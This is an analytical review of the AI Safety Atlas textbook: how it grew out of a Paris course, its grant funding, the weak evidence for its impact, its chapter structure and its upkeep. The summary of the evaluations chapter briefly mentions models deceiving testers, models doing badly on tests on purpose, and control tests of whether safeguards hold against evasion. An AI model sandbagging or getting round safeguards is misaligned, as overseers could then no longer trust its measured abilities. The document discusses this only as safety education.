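The boldest claim about careers is in Segerie's 2026 CV, where he writes that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. He adds that former participants now work at the EU's AI Office, the French AI company Mistral and LawZero, an organisation led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He doesn't credit any of these moves to the course, and the total is hard to check. According to the CV, others have repeated the bootcamp more than 20 times. At the 16 to 20 trainees per bootcamp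 that EffiSciences reported in 2023, 20 bootcamps would have had 320 to 400 participants. A very high share of them would have to have changed career to reach hundreds, unless there were many more bootcamps or CeSIA's other work accounted for much of the total.

### What students have said

There are almost no independent accounts by students. The 2024 Manifund application quotes four satisfied participants, all from ML4Good, although Segerie had by then taught more than 200 people across all his courses and bootcamps. The testimonials on *Impact*, the publicity page for the AI Safety Atlas textbook, also come from outside the course.

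A student at ENS Ulm from outside the organisers' circle lists "AI Safety Atlas (CesIA)" on a personal page called *Education & Projects*, among a dozen AI courses, along with reinforcement learning and computer vision. The student labels two other courses as MVA courses but not this one, which suggests that it was taught at ENS Ulm itself. The student also reports passing every course with the highest distinction, so this one may have been graded, but gives no opinion of the course.

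There is no evaluation for 2025–26. Segerie's CV dates his post as head teacher at both schools "2022 – present", which is some evidence that the course was still running, but the CV includes no results.

Harvard, by contrast, has public student ratings for an AI safety course taught in autumn 2025. Of the 65 students, 44 responded to the survey, and their average overall rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department's courses as a whole (Harvard, 2025). Ratings like these show whether students liked a course but don't measure whether it changed what they did next. The ENS organisers could find that out by writing to everyone who took the course in 2022–23 and asking what they are working on now. Tracing only 40 people would take a few days. Comparing them with MVA students who chose other modules that year would be harder, and would still have to allow for the AI safety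 students probably having been more interested in the subject to begin with.

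## How did the course become the AI Safety Atlas?

The AI Safety Atlas, CeSIA's free online textbook, grew out of the course's written materials. Segerie, Salle and Markov Grey called an early version *AI Safety Fundamentals Express*, presumably because it offered a quicker way through the AISF curriculum. Grey came to the project from AISF, not the Paris course. He had belonged to five AISF groups, some as a participant and some as a facilitator. During his first, in 2022, he wrote a one-page summary of every reading on the syllabus. Other groups shared the summaries, and the authors later said they had helped inspire the book.

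In October 2023 Grey started *AI Safety 101*, a series of draft chapters on the forum LessWrong, to which Segerie also contributed. The chapter numbers at first matched AISF's. For example, chapters 5.1 and 5.2 covered debate and adversarial training, and unit 5 of BlueDot Impact's 2023 course covered adversarial techniques. The numbering had diverged by May 2024, when Segerie, who posts as Charbel-Raphaël, published a new chapter on safety strategies as chapter 3, which in AISF covered goal misgeneralisation.

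### The grant and the new name

By spring 2024 the authors had worked on the text for seven or eight months without funding. They told donors on Manifund that it was about half finished and needed another six months. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, gave them $39,000. Kidd is a Manifund regrantor, which means Manifund gives him a budget to distribute. The grant for the textbook is the largest single donation on his public list.

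Kidd thought the AI safety research field should grow 10- to 100-fold over the next 10 to 20 years. He expected student groups to drive much of that growth, but thought they lacked ready-made curricula. He liked AISF, but saw no reason why BlueDot Impact and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit with its own textbook, should be the only suppliers of curricula. He also cared that the online book would be free and open-source, and that Segerie had already tried the material on students.

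He had some doubts. He didn't know Grey well, or Vincent Corruble, who had offered to proofread the book, and he advised the authors to find more editors with experience in strategy and governance. He gave only the minimum the project needed to go ahead. He gave partly because he thought Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, was unlikely to. Open Philanthropy later funded the project, and the Atlas names it as the funder.

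The book had its new name by 14 October 2024, when CeSIA gave a two-hour tutorial at Sorbonne University on the first chapters of "a new textbook, The AI Safety Atlas". In December, CeSIA was still "adapting and improving the course" into a textbook. All nine chapters existed by the time of a second Manifund application, made in February 2025 or later. The project had therefore taken a little longer than the six months planned.

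### Why write a textbook?

AISF and most courses based on it gave students a list of links to blog posts and research papers. The authors' main complaint was that students usually had to read more than the linked texts. A post written for other researchers assumes background knowledge, so a newcomer has to follow its links to understand it, and then the links in those texts.

The readings also used inconsistent terms. Where one writer used "specification gaming", another might use "reward hacking" or "proxy gaming", and students could not easily tell whether these were different ideas. Writers from philosophy, economics and mathematics sometimes expressed the same insight in different ways. The authors said that even working researchers who had learned the subject this way wasted time in discussions.

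A single text can define each term once and explain how the ideas connect. The authors borrowed an argument for this from Olah and Carter, who wrote in 2017 about "interpretive labor", the effort of understanding an idea. Writing a good explanation takes the same effort however many people read it, and it saves each of them the extra time they would need to understand a bad one.

In the second application, the authors claimed that each hour of their work would save hundreds of hours for others. Their own figures suggest a smaller return. They estimated that upgrading one section would take at least 20 hours, or 60 to 100 hours for a chapter of three to five sections. If an upgraded chapter saved an hour for each of the roughly 470 students a year that they listed, each hour of work would save about five to eight hours in the first year. That would still be a good use of time, and the return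 would grow with more readers.

### How good was their evidence?

Grey observed that half of an AISF group had typically dropped out by the fourth week. By the last week, often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 people still came regularly. These first-hand observations cover only a handful of groups, perhaps 60 people in all. They also don't show that the links caused the dropouts, because voluntary courses tend to lose people whatever the reading material. Students most often complained that they couldn't keep up and that the advertised reading times were much too short. Both complaints are about the amount of reading, which a textbook only reduces if it is shorter.

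To address this, the authors wanted a one-page summary of each chapter and a paragraph on each section, with proofs and code in appendices, but the book grew to more than 600 pages. A group that reads one chapter a week might still save some time, at least on the specification chapter. Its core reading time is 59 minutes, which is less than AISF estimated for its own weekly readings, and students thought AISF's estimate was too low.

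The 2024 application reports that 90 per cent of ML4Good participants preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials, but not how many people answered or what they were asked. The main problem is that the participants were at a bootcamp created by the same organisation as the draft, and may have wanted to please their hosts. They may also not have read much of BlueDot's material, and people can prefer a text without learning more from it. Chance is a smaller concern, because if only ten people had answered and each had picked at random, nine or more would have chosen the draft about 1 per cent of the time.

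The authors also said that students offered both the links and the single text overwhelmingly chose the text. What people choose to read is better evidence than what they say in a survey, but the authors gave no numbers for this claim.

The best evidence came from AISF groups in Germany and Russia, which had less reason to be polite. They had started using the draft without the authors' knowledge, and a facilitator in Moscow wrote to thank the authors. This shows that some teachers found the text more convenient than the links. Finding out whether it keeps students from leaving would require comparing completion rates between groups that used the text and groups that used the links. The authors report enrolment and ratings for groups that used the Atlas, but not completion rates.

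### From seven weeks to nine chapters

The Atlas keeps nearly all the subjects of the 2023 reading syllabus, in a different order.

| 2023 syllabus | Atlas chapter | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: AI progress and AGI | 1. Capabilities; 2. Risks | Split in two |
| None | 3. Strategies | Added |
| Week 7: governance | 4. Governance | Expanded and moved forward |
| None | 5. Evaluations | Added |
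| Week 2: reward misspecification | 6. Specification | Kept |
| Week 3: goal misgeneralisation | 7. Generalization | Kept |
| Weeks 4 and 5: task decomposition and adversarial techniques | 8. Scalable Oversight | Merged |
| Week 6: interpretability (optional) | 9. Interpretability | Now a standard chapter |
| Week 6: agent foundations (optional) | None | Dropped |

The strategies chapter took the material well beyond alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Segerie posted a version of the chapter in May 2024 as *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*. He said he had seen no major breakthrough in alignment in the past year and wanted to write down what he knew. He thought that ways to prevent misuse and harm to wider society were important and neglected.

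Segerie compared two approaches to misuse. Companies could keep the most dangerous models on their own servers, check who their customers are and watch for suspicious requests. This would give a few companies a lot of power, and if much of the world depended on one of them, its failure would affect everyone. Alternatively, society could accept that powerful models will spread and strengthen its defences, for instance by using AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software before attackers do. Segerie also regretted that alignment research was a mix of competing agendas and thought it needed more unity. A reader replied that trying many approaches is the right policy when nobody knows which will work.

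The evaluations chapter covers how to test whether a system is safe. Grey and Segerie (2025) published it separately as a literature review, *Safety by Measurement*, which divides the tests by what they measure. For example, a capability test for deception measures whether a model can deceive someone when the testers push it as hard as they can. A propensity test measures whether it tends to deceive by default, and a control test measures whether the safeguards would hold if the model tried to get around them.

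Testers can prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. When a model fails a test, a different prompt or a better tool might have brought the capability out, or the model may have done badly on purpose. Students on the 2023 course learned why a system might pursue the wrong goal. The new chapter adds ways to find out whether a particular system does.

Governance, which EffiSciences had put last in the syllabus, also moved and now comes before all the technical chapters. Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, joined Grey, Segerie and Salle as an author of the book, which partly met Kidd's request for more governance expertise.

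Of the ten chapters planned in 2024, only the one on agent foundations did not appear. The second application listed it as one of three possible new chapters, after those on cooperation between AI systems and on cybersecurity, and the applicants would write it only with the largest of four budgets, €183,000 for a year. The application gives no reason for this order, but the chapter was easy to postpone because it had always been optional.

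### The course rebuilt around its book

At first the book followed the course. Students read drafts, and the authors used their questions to decide what needed more explanation. Later, in the second application, the authors wrote that ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay "have built their university courses around our text". CeSIA's list of courses shows the same change, describing the earlier of two ENS courses as "using" Atlas materials and the later one, with seven sessions and a project, as "built using" them. Seven sessions are too few to give each of the nine chapters its own, so the teachers must have combined or omitted some.

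Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar, gave the only detailed account of teaching this way. In a comment on the second application, Berger wrote that the Atlas's facilitation guide "did most of the heavy-lifting for me". Berger found its questions for the class intriguing and entertaining, and also praised Segerie for asking students for feedback and revising the text in response.

A guide like this makes it easier for someone other than Segerie to lead a session, which was useful for a course that relied on one main lecturer and his slides. The guide also suggests that discussion took up a larger part of at least some classes. Berger was not a neutral reviewer, though. Grey and Segerie (2023) thank Berger for help with *Chapter 06*, on specification, and the comment appeared on a fundraising page.

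### Readers elsewhere

In the second application, the authors counted more than 400 students in six months. Their figures for individual programmes are mostly annual and add up to 460 to 480: 250 at ML4Good, about 100 on the ENS courses, about 80 in AI Safety Collab (an international programme of online groups) and 30 to 50 at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. The authors called the growth "largely organic", meaning they had spent nothing on marketing, but about three quarters of the students were on courses the organisers had created themselves.

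Outside use then grew. On its publicity page, the AI Safety Atlas project later put the total at about 700 students a year, half of them from ML4Good and ENS. Most of the increase came from AI Safety Collab, with more than 300 students in the second quarter of 2025. CeSIA's course list gives 236 participants for a "record-breaking" Collab group. If that is the same group, the figure of 300 was probably estimated before the course began. With either figure, the programme had roughly tripled in size. The publicity page also gives a figure of 7,300 independent readers a year, projected from web traffic.

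CeSIA lists 31 completed courses, 15 of which are ML4Good bootcamps. The list includes the first bootcamp, which took place before work on the book began. Some of the other courses are local groups within AI Safety Collab, which also has its own entry, so the number of courses overstates how widely the book has spread.

UBC is the clearest case of a university group that chose the Atlas and then used it again. Josh Thorsteinson, who organised the course there, called it the best and most up-to-date introduction he knew. He appears in the Atlas's acknowledgements, so he seems to have contributed to it as well. The book has also had some use outside teaching. The OECD's *AI safety solutions risk mapping* describes a framework, based partly on the Atlas, that matches types of AI risk with tools for reducing them.

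Readers gave newer chapters an average of 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7. The authors were aiming for 4.5 on how well readers felt they understood a chapter and how likely they were to recommend it. They attribute the improvement to experience, and for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter they also used a new AI-assisted literature search. They may be right, but the newer chapters may also cover easier subjects, and the authors don't give the number of ratings. Readers chose whether to fill in the form, so the averages may not represent all readers.

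Alejandro Acelas, an outside reader who was planning a bootcamp, watched a talk based on the risks chapter. He thought it was good overall but objected that it overstated two results on AI and biological weapons. In one case, the speaker had left out that the AI's plans contained critical errors and would not have worked.

### The other textbook

The nearest competitor is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks. In 2024 the Atlas team argued that the two books had different readers. Hendrycks's book was a broad introduction, and its one chapter on the safety of individual AI systems dealt mainly with risks. The Atlas team wanted to explain the proposed solutions in enough depth for readers to start contributing to research or engineering.

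The Center for AI Safety's (2024) description of its own book largely agrees. It presented the book as accessible to researchers and professors outside machine learning, and the book has chapters on safety engineering and collective action problems, which the Atlas lacks. The Atlas overstates one contrast by claiming that Hendrycks fits evaluations, monitoring and interpretability into a single subsection while the Atlas gives each a whole chapter, when it has no chapter on monitoring.

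The difference in readership has also narrowed. The 2024 application was aimed mainly at future engineers and researchers, but the published introduction also addresses policymakers and "concerned" citizens. The first four chapters cover many of the same topics as a general introduction, so the five technical chapters are the main reason for the Atlas to be a separate book.

### Keeping it up to date

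The authors said a big risk was that the book would go out of date, because new research might appear faster than they could add it by hand. They estimated that each chapter would take 60 to 100 hours, so one pass through the book would take one person three to five months of full-time work, and Grey was the only full-time member of the team. They hoped that AI tools for finding and summarising papers would speed this up. If not, they would have to cover less or raise money for more staff. Some parts of the website stay current without rewriting, such as embedded forecasts from prediction sites.

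Other parts have aged. The specification chapter lists its last update as December 2023, although the authors had put it among the first four to revise in even their cheapest plan. Its AI-generated audio version comes with a list of known errors. One is that the recording presents a hypothetical example, a cleaning robot that makes its own rubbish, as a real experiment. Another passage describes an alternative to training with human feedback but is out of date, because later research found the alternative less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

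The evaluations chapter is newer, but its subject changes faster. Grey and Segerie used FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to show how quickly tests become obsolete. The best score rose from under 2 per cent to 25.2 per cent within months. They also mentioned Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that researchers were developing to keep pace. Scores on that test have since risen well above the low first results, so the chapter's examples are dated, but its argument still holds.

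No 2026 edition has turned up. The latest dated record is an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory. The entry lists the project as active and was last modified in July 2026, but this is weak evidence that anyone is still revising the text. *Chapter 4*, by Martinet, Grey and Cizem, contains an undated second version of the governance chapter, with blank spaces for a paper's title and abstract. The authors probably meant to publish it separately, as they had done with evaluations. CeSIA has also posted a series of YouTube lectures based on the book.
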